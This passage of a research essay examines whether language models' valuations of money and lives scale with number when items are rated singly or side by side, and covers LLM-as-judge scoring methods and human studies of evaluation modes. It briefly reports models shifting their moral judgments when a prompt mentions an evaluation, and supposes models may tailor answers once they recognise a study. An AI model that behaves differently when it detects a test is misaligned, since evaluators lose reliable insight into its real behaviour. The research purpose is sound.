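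Even if $2.85 were correct, it could not show that the preference for Rokia had shrunk, because that also depends on how much the statistical victims received in the same condition. In the published split, Rokia's lead grew from 16 cents to $1.19. Some of this growth is due to the budget, because a model that sees one cause can give it up to $5 regardless of what it would give the other, while in the joint condition every dollar for Rokia is a dollar less for the statistical victims. The result is better evidence that Rokia stayed ahead than of how much comparison changed the size of her lead.

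We also learn little from it about how models respond to number. Rokia is one person with a name, an age and a story, and her text includes a promise that the gift will change her life for the better. The statistical text lists millions of hungry people but doesn't include what a gift would do for any of them. A model could favour Rokia because it responds to stories, because it ignores numbers, or because it estimates that $5 will achieve more for one girl than for a continent. Kogut and Ritov's joint condition was closer to a test of number because their students saw pictures and names in both cases.

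### Models answering as study participants

In all three experiments, the model was first told that it was a participant in a behavioural economics study and should answer "naturally and honestly as a person would". A model that follows this instruction may answer with its prediction of what a person would give, which may differ from its answer to a plain question about value.

The models may well have recognised the material, too. Raiyan took Rokia's story and much of the wording from a well-known 2007 experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic. When asked about the identifiable victim effect by name in a follow-up question, the models described it correctly in 94.5% of their answers. But they don't seem to have simply repeated the published results. In the 2007 experiment, people who had learned about the effect gave less to the identified child and no more to the statistical victims.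 The models gave the child the same as before and the statistical victims 18 cents less.

Averages across the 16 models also hide opposite preferences. In the first experiment, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave $4.72 to the named child and $3.12 to the statistical victims, while GPT-5.2 gave $3.27 and $3.95. Claude Opus 4.6 gave almost the same to both. Some of these preferences depend on temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. With randomness turned off, GPT-5.2 gave $4.20 to the child and $3.80 to the statistical victims, but at a moderate setting it gave $3.00 to the child and $4.00 to the statistical victims.

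The models' gifts also depended on how they were told to reason. When they were asked to think step by step about the situation, how many people could be helped and how to use the money well, the difference between gifts to the child and gifts to the statistical victims grew from 17 to 42 cents in the child's favor. When they were asked to think about lives saved per dollar and total welfare, the difference disappeared, mostly because gifts to the statistical victims rose from $2.83 to $3.23. So the models can give more weight to large groups when told what to do with the numbers, even if they see only one cause.

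### Choices between numbers of lives

When language models choose between two outcomes that both state how many will be saved, they almost always choose the one with the larger number. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, collected such choices from seven models, including Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They used separate lists of outcomes for people of different religions, people of different nationalities and animal species. Each outcome paired a number with a kind of beneficiary, such as 60 giant pandas saved from dying. A fourth list, of political policies, had no numbers.

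In each question, the model had to pick one of two outcomes from the same list. Zhou and Ackerman presented every sampled pair in both orders, with randomness turned off, and counted an unusable answer as half a vote for each side. They then fitted utilities with the Thurstone model, as Mazeika and colleagues had done, using a median of about 9,100 questions for each model and list. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting.

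Zhou and Ackerman checked whether utility rises with number by comparing the order of the numbers with the order of the fitted utilities for each religion, nationality and species. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical. The average was 0.9998, and the lowest for any model on any list was 0.9979. For animals and nationalities, every model scored 1.0000. Saving more members of a group therefore ranked above saving fewer in practically every case.

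This result concerns lives, unlike the experiments on money, and the outcomes state how many will survive, unlike Raiyan's donations. But the Spearman correlation uses only the order of the utilities, so it doesn't measure curvature. The study also didn't have the models rate the same outcomes separately, so it can't show whether they would respond less to number if they saw one outcome at a time.

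Language models don't always rank larger groups higher when the beneficiaries differ. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus ranked one human above every group of animals on the list, including groups of 60. Qwen3.6 Plus also put 60 cockroaches among its three lowest-ranked outcomes. Both models preferred 60 humans to one, so they do take numbers into account, but they apparently give species much more weight.

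The species list also shows how much the distances between utilities can depend on the other options. For MiMo, going from one human to 60 raised the fitted utility by 0.52, about 11% of the distance between the top and bottom of the list. On the nationality list, groups of 60 took the top three places and single people the bottom three for all seven models. The lists probably differ because one human and 60 humans both beat nearly every animal, so choices against animals hardly separate them, whereas choices against other numbers of people do. Estimating curvature from the species list alone could misleadingly suggest that MiMo places little weight on whether one person or 60 survive.

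Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether the rankings affect what a model does. They told each model that it was competing to write the best essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. A panel of other language models then compared texts written for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes, without being told which was which. Across 8,400 comparisons, leaving out ties, the panel chose the text for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Telling a model directly to try harder led the panel to choose its text 76.8% of the time.

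Each of these writing prompts mentioned only one outcome. The models wrote no better for the chance to save 1,000 people than for no reward at all, but they wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they did take in the text about consequences. This is a reason to doubt that good outcomes motivate models in this setting. It doesn't show whether models disregard the size of a number they see on its own, or whether saving 1,000 lives seems better to them than saving 10.

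### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have asked language models to value different numbers of lives both in independent prompts and side by side while changing nothing else, though an informal test may exist on a blog or forum. Raiyan's joint condition is closest in subject, and Marks and Vollberg's money experiment is closest in design. Those two studies and Zhou and Ackerman's all tested Kimi K2.5, so it would be a natural model to test first, alongside newer ones.

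The outcomes should state how many people survive, as in "A rescue team reaches N people trapped by a flood, and all of them survive." Only N would change. The sentence leaves out names, ages and nationalities because each could affect the answer. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices ranked American lives below Chinese lives and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones, although the model may deny this preference when asked directly.

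Suitable values of N would be 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000. These include the sizes of the two rescues in the original question and give enough points to show the shape of the curve. A single person could be an extra case, but the main comparison should start at 10 because "one person" is likely to make the reader imagine an individual.

Every rating condition should ask the same question, such as how good the outcome is, on the same scale. Ratings from 0 to 100 are easy to compare with those in earlier studies, but the upper limit can flatten the curve. The researchers could therefore repeat everything on an open-ended scale, where restoring a flooded library counts as 10 and the model may answer with any number. This fixed reference point contains no number of lives and would appear in every condition.

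Researchers can also use this second scale to detect copying by setting the library at 70 instead of 10 in half of the prompts. A model that judges the rescue against the library should give answers seven times as high in those prompts, while one that repeats N would not change its answer.

The simplest version compares independent prompts with a list, but the money experiment left several possible explanations for the difference between the two. The following conditions would help to distinguish these explanations.

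| Condition | What the prompt contains | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Independent prompt | one rescue | rates it |
| Unrelated text first | one rescue, after questions and answers on other subjects | rates it |
| Earlier answers in view | one rescue, after questions about other rescues and the model's answers | rates it |
| All rescues in view | seven rescues in random order | rates one of them |
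| One list | seven rescues in random order | rates all seven |
| Pairwise choice | two outcomes, shown in both orders | picks one |

The second condition shows whether earlier text changes ratings even when it contains no rescues. It might, since Raiyan's models gave the named child $2.84 after five arithmetic problems and $3.35 after five questions about their feelings.

In the fourth condition, the model can compare all seven rescues but gives only one answer, as it does in an independent prompt. If the curve is steeper here, the list format can't be responsible. If it becomes steeper only when the model rates all seven, the format is the more likely cause. Comparing the third and fourth conditions would give some idea of whether the model's own earlier answers affect its later ones, or whether only the other numbers in the prompt do.

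Two details of Marks and Vollberg's list prompt would need to change for a list of rescues. The prompt illustrated the answer format with the ratings 20, −15 and 8, and a model might spread its own answers over a similar range. Blank placeholders would avoid this. Their list also alternated gains and losses, whereas a list of rescues contains only gains. Random order matters more when every item is a gain, because the model could just continue the trend if the numbers ascended.

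The pairwise choices should compare rescues with each other and with other goods, such as a restored forest or a new hospital wing. The model should also rate these goods in independent prompts, so the researchers can check whether the ratings predict its choices.

The prompts should not ask the model to answer as a person would. The first round should ask for the answer alone, and a second round should allow the same amount of reasoning in every condition, without suggesting what to reason about. Each prompt needs several runs at more than one temperature, given that GPT-5.2's preference reversed. Testing 20 different sentences is more useful than repeating one sentence a thousand times, because it shows whether the result depends on floods, rescue teams or the word "good".

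If the evaluability account applies to models, the curve should be nearly flat in independent prompts and after unrelated text, and steeper once the context includes other numbers of lives. A further version could test the role of knowledge by telling the model, in an independent prompt, that such rescues usually save between 10 and 10,000 people, which should also steepen the curve. A model that has learned from its training text what counts as a large rescue should show much the same curve in every condition.

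The remaining difficulty is that models may recognise the experiment more easily in some conditions than in others. A prompt about one rescue reveals little about the experiment's purpose, but a list of seven rescues that differ only in the number of survivors makes it obvious that the researcher is interested in numbers. A model could then give the answers it thinks a careful reasoner should give. Recognition alone could therefore make the curve for the list steeper.

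Mentioning an evaluation in the prompt can change how much weight models give to victims. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to judge 32 scenarios about starting a war. The probability of success was the most influential factor for 17 of the models. Adding one sentence that referred to an evaluation made civilian victims the most influential factor for 12 of them, with the scenarios unchanged.

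The missing experiment could add a similar sentence to half of its prompts in every condition. If the sentence steepens the curve in independent prompts, part of the difference between separate and joint evaluation may come from models detecting a test. The experiment could also mix the seven rescues with unrelated outcomes, so that the list looks less like a test of numbers.

Afterwards, researchers could show the model the material in a new prompt and ask what the study is about and how people would answer. The question should be open-ended, because a model that can explain the identifiable victim effect when asked about it by name, as most of Raiyan's could, may still not have noticed that it was taking part in a study of it. The model may be imitating the human result if its own ratings closely match its predictions for people, including ratings that barely change with the number of lives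 when each rescue is rated alone but rise steeply when the rescues are rated in a list. In that case, wordings that the model doesn't recognise would be better evidence.

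## What follows for utilities elicited one item at a time

Suppose an aid organisation asks a language model to score a long list of projects, each in its own independent prompt. It then divides each score by the project's cost and funds the projects with the highest ratios. If the model scores lives the way models score money when they see one sum at a time, the organisation will pass over large projects that would save far more people for the same money. The argument has three premises:

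1. The scores come from independent prompts.
2. Scores from independent prompts rise too slowly with the number of lives.
3. People add the scores, divide them by cost or trade them off against each other, as if they were amounts on one scale.

If all three are true, the resulting decisions undervalue large outcomes.

Scoring one item at a time is common. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of how models grade mathematical solutions, notes that single-item scores are particularly important where people need an absolute judgment. Its examples are rubric-based grading, feedback to students, and reward modelling, in which one model learns to score another's answers during training. Scoring items singly also takes less computation than comparing them in pairs. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the work grows in proportion to the number of texts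 when a model scores each one alone, but with the square of that number when it compares them in pairs. Mazeika and colleagues, however, fitted their utilities to choices rather than single scores, so the argument doesn't apply to those utilities.

It is less certain that the scores rise too slowly. In Marks and Vollberg's experiments with money, every exponent from independent prompts was well below 1, but we don't have the same measurement for lives. Whether the rise is too slow also depends on what the scores are used for. For an organisation that wants to save as many people as it can on a fixed budget, any exponent well below 1 is too low. It doesn't matter whether the model sees little value in the additional lives or just compresses its ratings into a narrow range, because the organisation's calculation uses only the scores.

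Whether anyone does arithmetic with the scores depends on the user. Charity evaluators and health economists routinely divide benefits by costs, and someone with a column of scores may well divide those by costs too. Reinforcement learning trains a model to raise its average reward, so if the rewards are single-item scores, training in effect adds them up. At an exponent of 0.2, saving 100 people for certain earns a reward of 2.5, while an even chance of saving 1,000 people or nobody earns 2.0 on average. Training would then favour the safe option, although the gamble saves five times as many people on average.

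### Two programmes

Programme A saves 1,000 lives at a cost of 10, and programme B saves one life at a cost of 1, so A saves 100 times as many lives per unit of cost. The table compares the programmes, assuming a model's scores follow a power curve on which saving one life scores 1. The example is only illustrative, because its exponents, 0.2 for independent prompts and 0.95 for a list, resemble those for money rather than lives.

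| Exponent | A's score | A's score per unit of cost | B's score per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.33 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 708 | 71 | 1 |

With an exponent of 0.2 the organisation funds B, and with 0.95 it funds A. The choice changes at the exponent equal to the logarithm of the cost ratio divided by the logarithm of the ratio of lives, which here is one third. In Marks and Vollberg's gambling experiment, all nine models had exponents for gains below one third in independent prompts. The two models that also rated the sums with earlier ratings in view had exponents above one third in that condition, though GPT-5 nano's was only 0.34.

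The tipping point rises as the two programmes get closer in cost per life. If A cost 500, it would still save twice as many people per unit of cost as B, but the exponent would have to be above 0.90 for A to rank above B.

Even if an exponent of 0.2 is the model's considered view, the model should choose A. If B can be repeated, a budget of 10 saves either 1,000 lives through A or 10 through B, and any utility curve that rises with the number of lives ranks 1,000 above 10. B seems better value only when one small rescue is scored and the result is multiplied by ten, which treats the tenth life as worth as much as the first. On the model's own curve, ten lives together score only 1.6, rather than 10.

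Adding scores gives consistent totals only when the exponent is 1. With an exponent of 0.2, the same 1,000 lives score 4 as one programme, 25 as ten programmes of 100 lives each, and 1,000 as separate rescues of one person. An applicant could therefore raise its total score by splitting a large programme into small ones, without saving any more people.

### When a flat curve matters

A flat curve does little harm if the user just wants to rank outcomes that differ only in the number of lives, because any rising curve puts them in the right order.

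In practice, scores on a very flat curve can also fail to rank the outcomes, because models tend to reuse a few round numbers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score answers to user questions from 0 to 100, each in its own prompt. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and it gave two answers to the same question the same score in 67% of comparisons. If a model's scores rise by 2 points for each tenfold increase in lives and it answers in multiples of 5, rescues of 10 and 100 people may well get the same score.

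Asking several times and averaging the scores reduces ties. In a pilot with 500 questions, Landesberg found that averaging five scores per answer reduced ties for first place from 99% of questions to 29%. The accuracy of the final pick rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, and the method used five times as many prompts.

The harm is more serious when outcomes also differ in some other way. Suppose a vivid detail, such as a child's name and story, raises a score by 20%. A rescue without that detail can reach the same score by saving more people, but how many more depends heavily on the exponent. The table shows how many times as many lives it must save.

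| Exponent | Detail adds 20% | Detail adds 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| 0.05 | 38 | 3,325 |

If utility grows as the number of lives raised to the power p, a detail that multiplies utility by some factor can offset a difference in lives equal to that factor raised to the power 1/p. A small bias that would hardly matter on a steep curve can therefore decide the ranking on a flat one. In Raiyan's donation experiments, a full description raised the average gift to a single child by 8%. At p = 0.05, an effect of that size would outweigh a fourfold difference in lives.

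### Whether rescaling repairs the scores

A researcher can correct scores that are too flat by stretching them afterwards, but only if the same transformation fits every item. For example, if every score follows N^0.2, raising each one to the fifth power gives back N, and A's score of 4 becomes about 1,000 again.

Transforming the scores does not correct for a vivid detail, because no increasing transformation can change which of two scores is higher. Suppose the detail adds 20% to a rescue's score. At an exponent of 0.2, a rescue of 100 people with the detail scores 3.01, and a plain rescue of 200 scores 2.89. Raising these scores to the fifth power gives 249 and 200. The smaller rescue is still ahead, and by a wider margin, because the transformation magnifies the effect of the detail along with the effect of the number.

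Marks and Vollberg's results suggest that one transformation wouldn't fit even a set of outcomes as uniform as sums of money. Gemini 3 Flash had an exponent of 0.15 for gains and 0.35 for losses, so making its ratings proportional to the money takes roughly a seventh power for gains and a third power for losses. Llama 3.1 70B's fitted curves cross near £2, with losses rated more strongly than equal gains below that point and less strongly above it. For this model, no formula that uses only the size of a rating can give equal values to a £1 gain and a £1 loss, or to a £10 gain and a £10 loss. GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 both had higher exponents for stock prices than for gambling, so a correction fitted to one story would be wrong for the other.

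Stretching the ratings also magnifies rounding. GPT-4o mini's exponent for gains is 0.03, so its ratings would have to be raised to about the 33rd power, which would make a rating of 49 count about twice as much as a rating of 48.

Landesberg tested a similar repair on five models that judged answers to user questions. He fitted the increasing curve that best converted each model's scores into reference ratings. The scores' correlation with these ratings improved by about 23% on average, but the choice of the best answer did not improve. Adding answer length to the conversion broke many of the ties, but often the wrong way.

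Rescaling is safe for rescues that differ only in number, but anyone with a list of such rescues could ignore the scores and use the number of lives instead.

### Scoring answers singly or in pairs

There is much more evidence on a related use of language models, judging answers written by other models. A judge can rate each answer in its own prompt (pointwise) or choose between two answers (pairwise). These studies concern the quality of texts rather than lives, but they show whether a model can distinguish two items it scores the same.

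A model that gives two answers the same score separately can often tell which is better when it sees them together. Landesberg compared separate scoring with side-by-side judgement on 7,000 pairs of answers, using GPT-5 as the judge. The separate scores tied in 60% of pairs. When GPT-5 saw both answers and could still declare a tie, it did so in only 4%. Among the pairs where the separate scores tied but the reference ratings favoured one answer, it nearly always picked a winner, and the pick was right 78.5% of the time. Separate ratings of rescues might also hide differences that a model can detect.

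The two methods also give conflicting results. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustJudge* that when Llama 3.1 70B scored answers from 1 to 5, its scores conflicted with its own pairwise verdicts in 23% of cases. These include cases where the model gave two answers the same score but preferred one in the pairwise comparison, so part of this figure reflects the coarse scale. Conflicts fell to 15% when they had the model score out of 100 and averaged its possible scores, weighted by probability.

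That solution targets the order of the scores and may not restore the distances between them. The formula, as Wang and colleagues print it, makes the weights on all 100 scores nearly equal. A judge certain of a score of 90 and a judge certain of 10 would end up at about 51 and 50. The ranking would survive, but the numbers would be useless for dividing by cost. (Their code may work differently.)

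However, pairwise choices can produce differences that don't exist. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave four openly available models pairs of answers that followed formatting instructions equally well and differed only in style. When the models scored each answer separately, the scores correctly tied for 85–93% of the pairs. When they compared the two answers directly, they could declare a tie but did so only 2–7% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two small OpenAI models gave two sets of answers almost the same scores when rating them separately, but still picked winners in pairwise choices, and the winners often changed when the question was repeated.

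In another experiment, Tripathi and colleagues took the answer that a model had judged worse and rewrote it to sound more confident, wordier or more flattering, without changing its content. This flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of those based on single scores. A judge that gives almost everything the same score has few preferences to flip, so insensitivity could explain some of the gap. It doesn't explain all of it, because models were also better at detecting broken instructions in confident-sounding answers when they scored each answer separately.

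The risk was known before these studies. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested language models as judges on 319 pairs in which one answer looked good but failed to do what the user asked. GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the right answer 52% of the time from single scores and at most 36% of the time in pairwise choices. The gap was small for GPT-4o, which got 88% right from single scores and at most 86% in pairs. Pairwise choice was clearly better on ordinary answers, where GPT-4o got 69% right in pairs and 52% from single scores.

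Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 wrong pairwise verdicts. In 64 of them, the model had correctly described what was wrong with the bad answer and then chosen it anyway. The model did better on the deceptive pairs when it reasoned about each answer in a separate prompt before comparing them.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* cites earlier work in which texts designed to fool a judge did so more easily when the judge scored one text at a time than when it compared texts.

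Neither single scores nor pairwise choices are always more accurate. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant overall difference in how well the two methods agreed with the reference judgments. Many models gave every reply the same single score, so those scores could not distinguish better replies from worse ones. But Qwen 2.5 72B did vary its scores, and on one criterion they agreed with the reference judgments better than its pairwise choices did. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), the same model's single scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with a scale fitted to people's pairwise choices, compared with 0.85 for experts who scored the texts directly.

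A confident tone counted for more in pairs than in separate evaluation. This doesn't fit the evaluability account very well, since tone is easy to recognise in a single answer and so should count for more there. It may have happened because tone was the main difference between answers that were otherwise equal. Pairwise choice should therefore be safer when two rescues differ greatly in size, because the number is an obvious and relevant difference. It would be riskier when the rescues are about the same size and one comes with a moving story.

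### Remedies and their costs

Every remedy gives the model something to compare an outcome with, and the remedies differ mainly in how much they give it. The table shows how many prompts each would take for 500 outcomes, the number Mazeika and colleagues used. The counts assume one answer per prompt or list, with each pair presented in both orders.

| Method | Prompts | What the model sees besides the outcome |
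|---|---|---|
| Independent prompts | 500 | nothing |
| Fixed reference items | 500 | the same few outcomes each time |
| Open-ended scale with a unit | 500 | the unit |
| Earlier ratings in view | 500, in sequence | all outcomes rated so far |
| Lists of 25 | 20 | 24 other outcomes |
| Pairwise, 15 opponents each | 7,500 | one other outcome |
| Pairwise, every pair | 249,500 | one other outcome |

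A researcher could add the same reference item to every prompt, such as a statement that rescuing 100 people scores 50. This adds only a few words, and the model would rate every outcome against the same item, so the scores should be easier to compare with each other.

Researchers can inadvertently supply the answer through the example scores in their prompt. If saving 10 people scores 1 and saving 1,000 scores 100, the scores imply an exponent of 1. If the scores are 40 and 60 instead, they imply an exponent of 0.09. A model that follows instructions will reproduce whichever curve it was given. Researchers can avoid this by giving scores only to outcomes that don't involve lives, such as a restored library, or by naming two rescues without scoring either.

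There is little evidence on how reference items affect language models' judgments. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, had models rate the difficulty of exam questions without any reference questions, and suggest that the models may have lacked the information to match their ratings to real difficulty. They didn't test whether adding that information would help. Unit asking, a similar idea tested on people, raised donations without making them more sensitive to number. A reference item could also change how people feel about an outcome. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026) describes a study in which people gave less to an identified victim when they also saw statistics about the wider problem, almost as little as when they saw the statistics alone.

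Showing the model its earlier ratings made its ratings of money and stock prices more proportional in Marks and Vollberg's experiments, but the curves varied so much between runs that researchers would need many runs in different orders. They also couldn't send the prompts all at once, because each prompt depends on the previous answers. With a record of about 60 words per outcome, the model would read about 7.5 million words in a single run over 500 outcomes, compared with 30,000 if the prompts were independent.

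Starting every run with the same few ratings would make the runs more alike, but those ratings would then act as fixed reference items and raise the same problem of who chooses them.

Lists produced the straightest curves in the money experiment, and they need the fewest prompts. But the model's answer about one outcome can depend on what else is in the list. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank three answers, then replaced one of the answers with another. This reversed the order of the two unchanged answers in 7–11% of cases when the replaced answer came last, and in 14–17% when it came first.

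Researchers with hundreds of outcomes may have to split them into several lists, and a score of 60 in one list may not mean the same as 60 in another. They could include a few of the same outcomes in every list and use them to align the scores. This again assumes that one transformation fits every item in a list, though that is more plausible when the model rated the items together.

Xiong and colleagues compared pairwise choices with single ratings on 1,195 questions from two medical licensing exams. Six openly available language models judged which of two questions was harder, and the researchers turned the choices into a scale with the Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to Thurstone's. The best language model's scale had a rank correlation with real difficulty of 0.42 on one exam and 0.44 on the other, compared with 0.35 and 0.41 for its single ratings from 0 to 100. Pairwise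 choices did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons between the two methods.

A scale can be fitted without comparing every pair. Most models reached about 95% of their final correlation with 10 to 15 of the 40 comparisons per question that Xiong and colleagues collected. More comparisons helped the weakest judge little. Pairwise comparisons may also be less necessary for stronger models, since single ratings from Claude Opus 5 did about as well as the best prediction that combined several kinds of evidence from the smaller models.

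Comparing answers in pairs can lead to worse decisions than scoring them one at a time. When Landesberg had models choose the best of four answers by comparing all six pairs, GPT-4.1 mini captured 12% of the possible improvement over a random pick, compared with 26% using single scores. In a pilot with only 40 questions, GPT-5 captured 69% using pairs and 80% using single scores. The pairwise method used at least twice as much text for both models.

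A fitted scale has an arbitrary zero, so dividing its utilities by cost is meaningless. Adding "nothing happens" as an outcome would supply a natural zero, but a model will presumably always choose any rescue over nothing, which leaves the distance between them undefined.

The prompt could use an open-ended scale on which saving one life counts as 1 and the model can answer with any number. This removes the upper limit, and if the model uses the scale as intended, its scores are multiples of that unit and can be meaningfully divided by cost. Marks and Vollberg suggest scales without limits as a next step but did not try them.

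Adding more numbers to a scale may not help much, because GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 whole numbers that Landesberg offered it. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found similar clustering on a scale from 1 to 10, where good answers often scored above 8 and worse ones only slightly lower. An open-ended scale has no maximum for scores to cluster near. But if the unit is one life, a model that copies the number of lives gives the same answer as one that multiplies that number by the value of a life, so researchers would have to vary the unit to detect copying.

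An organisation that only needs to decide how to spend its budget may not need scores. It can ask the model to choose between the outcomes the same money would buy. With a budget of 10, the choice is between 1,000 lives through programme A and 10 lives through ten copies of B, so the model only has to recognise which number is larger. This works for a few scalable programmes with known costs, but it becomes unwieldy with hundreds of projects that do different kinds of good.

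## Which judgment should count

Most of these remedies are based on the assumption that a model judges an outcome better when it can compare it with another. But a steeper curve isn't necessarily more accurate, and researchers disagree about which kind of judgment to trust. Some defend joint evaluation, while others think separate evaluation is better for certain purposes. Still others don't think either mode is more trustworthy in general, or doubt that there is a fixed valuation for either to reveal.

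### Joint evaluation as a check on emotion

Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School has long recommended joint evaluation for moral decisions. In *Joint evaluation as a real-world tool for managing emotional assessments of morality*, Bazerman, Gino and colleagues (2011) argue that people who consider one option at a time rely more on emotion, which can lead to ethical failures that more deliberate thinking would avoid. *The Morality of Joint versus Separate Decisions* (Bazerman, 2015) presents joint evaluation as a way to make decisions more consistent with people's long-term preferences.

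Applied to rescues, the argument is that people who rate saving 10 lives and saving 1,000 about the same don't believe the other 990 lives count for nothing, and would presumably want to change their ratings if they saw both. The evaluability account supports the same conclusion without appealing to emotion. On that account, people cared about the number all along but needed a comparison to use it. This version is easier to apply to language models, because we can't assume that feelings make a model's ratings insensitive to the number.

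Kaplan objected that Bazerman and his co-authors had falsely separated an emotional self from a reasoning self. In *Reply*, Shu, Bazerman and colleagues (2013) agreed that emotion and reasoning occur together in both joint and separate evaluation, and said they had claimed only that emotion has more influence in the latter.

A more serious problem is that comparison can make people consistent without making them agree. Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues studied two well-known moral problems in *If You're Going to Do Wrong*. In one, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person into its path. People who consider the problems separately often accept diverting the trolley but not pushing the person, which fits the principle that it is worse to use someone's death as a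 means than to cause it as a side effect.

When participants considered both problems together, they rejected that principle. Some approved of acting in both cases because it saves more lives, while others rejected acting in either because it causes harm. Barak-Corren and colleagues therefore warn that joint evaluation could polarise moral judgment. When participants had to choose between two harmful actions, they preferred the one that saved more lives, even though they found it more aversive.

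Two rescues that differ only in size should cause less disagreement, because hardly anyone would prefer the smaller one. But people who see both may still disagree about how much better the larger one is. One person may decide that saving 1,000 lives is worth a hundred times as much as saving 10, and another that it is worth twice as much. Joint evaluation lets each of them apply their principle, but it doesn't show which principle is right.

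### Distinction bias

Hsee and Zhang argue that comparison can also mislead, because people often choose between several options but then live with only one. In their first study, 249 students imagined they were selling a book of their own poems on campus. One group saw four sales figures together and predicted how happy they would be with each. Four other groups saw one figure each. The table shows average answers on a scale from 1 (extremely unhappy) to 9 (extremely happy).

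| Buyers so far | All four figures in view | One figure in view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who saw all four figures expected to be much happier with 240 buyers than with 80. Among students who each saw only one figure, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Hsee and Zhang call the first group's overestimate "distinction bias". It affects differences of degree, such as 80 buyers against 240, but not differences in kind, such as no buyers against some. Students who saw all four figures expected a smaller gain from the first 80 buyers than was implied by the answers of students who saw only one.

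Those students only imagined their feelings, but another study used real experiences. 243 students in China either chose between two tasks or did one without knowing about the other. One task was to write about a personal failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate, and the other was to write about a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65% of those who chose picked the failure and the larger chocolate, whether for themselves or for other students. But among students who had no choice, those who wrote about a success were much happier (2.41 against −0.71, on a scale from −4 to 4), and the size of the chocolate made no significant difference.

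*Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of the experiments and reproduced the poem-book result, but an online record of replications of Hsee and Zhang lists the overall outcome as mixed.

### Whether distinction bias applies to lives

To call a judgment biased, we need a standard to measure it against. Hsee and Zhang's standard is how happy people are with the one outcome they get. They point out that the joint answers in earlier studies could not count as biased, because those studies didn't ask anyone to predict an experience.

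The survivors of a rescue, rather than the people who rate it, will experience it, and surviving is no less valuable to one of them because 999 others survived too. A person who values the larger rescue a hundred times as much is therefore counting how many people will have that experience, not exaggerating how good it will be for any one of them.

Hsee and Zhang's own advice supports joint evaluation here. They recommend separate evaluation when someone wants to maximise the pleasure of consuming one thing in isolation, and joint evaluation when the goal is something else and comparison makes it easier to achieve. Their example is an admissions officer looking for the applicants with the greatest academic potential. Someone deciding which rescue to fund is in a similar position.

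The case for separate evaluation would be stronger if the purpose of giving were to make the donor feel good, since a donor who saves 10 people and hears of no other rescue may feel as good as one who saves 1,000. It is also stronger for what survivors experience, such as lasting disability. A judge who sees two rescues that leave people with different degrees of disability may overestimate how differently the survivors will feel. Listing rescues together could therefore improve judgments of number but worsen judgments of severity.

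The poem-book study also shows how joint evaluation can make a good outcome look bad. Students who saw only 80 buyers expected to be happy, but those who saw that figure beside 160 and 240 expected to be unhappy. A model that rates a rescue of 10 people beside one of 10,000 may likewise give the small rescue a rating near zero. That rating is fine for comparing the two rescues, but it would mislead an organisation that took it to mean saving 10 people isn't worthwhile.

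Separate and joint evaluations may agree if a judge knows enough about the attribute. When Hsee and Zhang repeated the poem-book study with a professor's grades instead of sales, the separate and joint curves almost coincided. Students already knew how good a B was. The missing experiment would test, among other things, whether language models know as much about numbers of lives.

### Sunstein on errors in both modes

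The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks it is a mistake to trust either joint or separate evaluation in general. In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), he accepts that people overlook characteristics they can't evaluate without a comparison, but questions whether their joint judgments are any more reliable. Comparison makes some characteristics easy to judge, and people may then give them more weight than they deserve.

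Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), a blog post about the paper, describes one of its examples, in which one candidate for Congress would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanour conviction, and another would create 1,000 jobs and has no convictions. People who see only one candidate rate the one with the clean record higher, while people who see both prefer the one who would create more jobs. It isn't obvious which group is mistaken, because those who saw one candidate may have neglected the jobs, and those who saw both may have given too little weight to the conviction.

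Joint evaluation gives people more information, but that does not necessarily make it better, because people who see every option can still concentrate on the wrong difference. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) summarises Sunstein as distinguishing full information from full rationality.

Sunstein also warns that sellers can exploit both separate and joint evaluation. When buyers see one product, a seller can emphasise a good feature that is easy to judge alone, such as an intact cover. When buyers compare products, the seller can emphasise a difference that seems important but will hardly affect them. Charities could do the same when applying to an organisation that scores projects with a language model. If the model sees one application at a time, a charity could begin with a moving story about a child. If it sees several, the charity could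 give a large, easily compared number, such as how many people it "reaches", which may have little to do with how many it saves.

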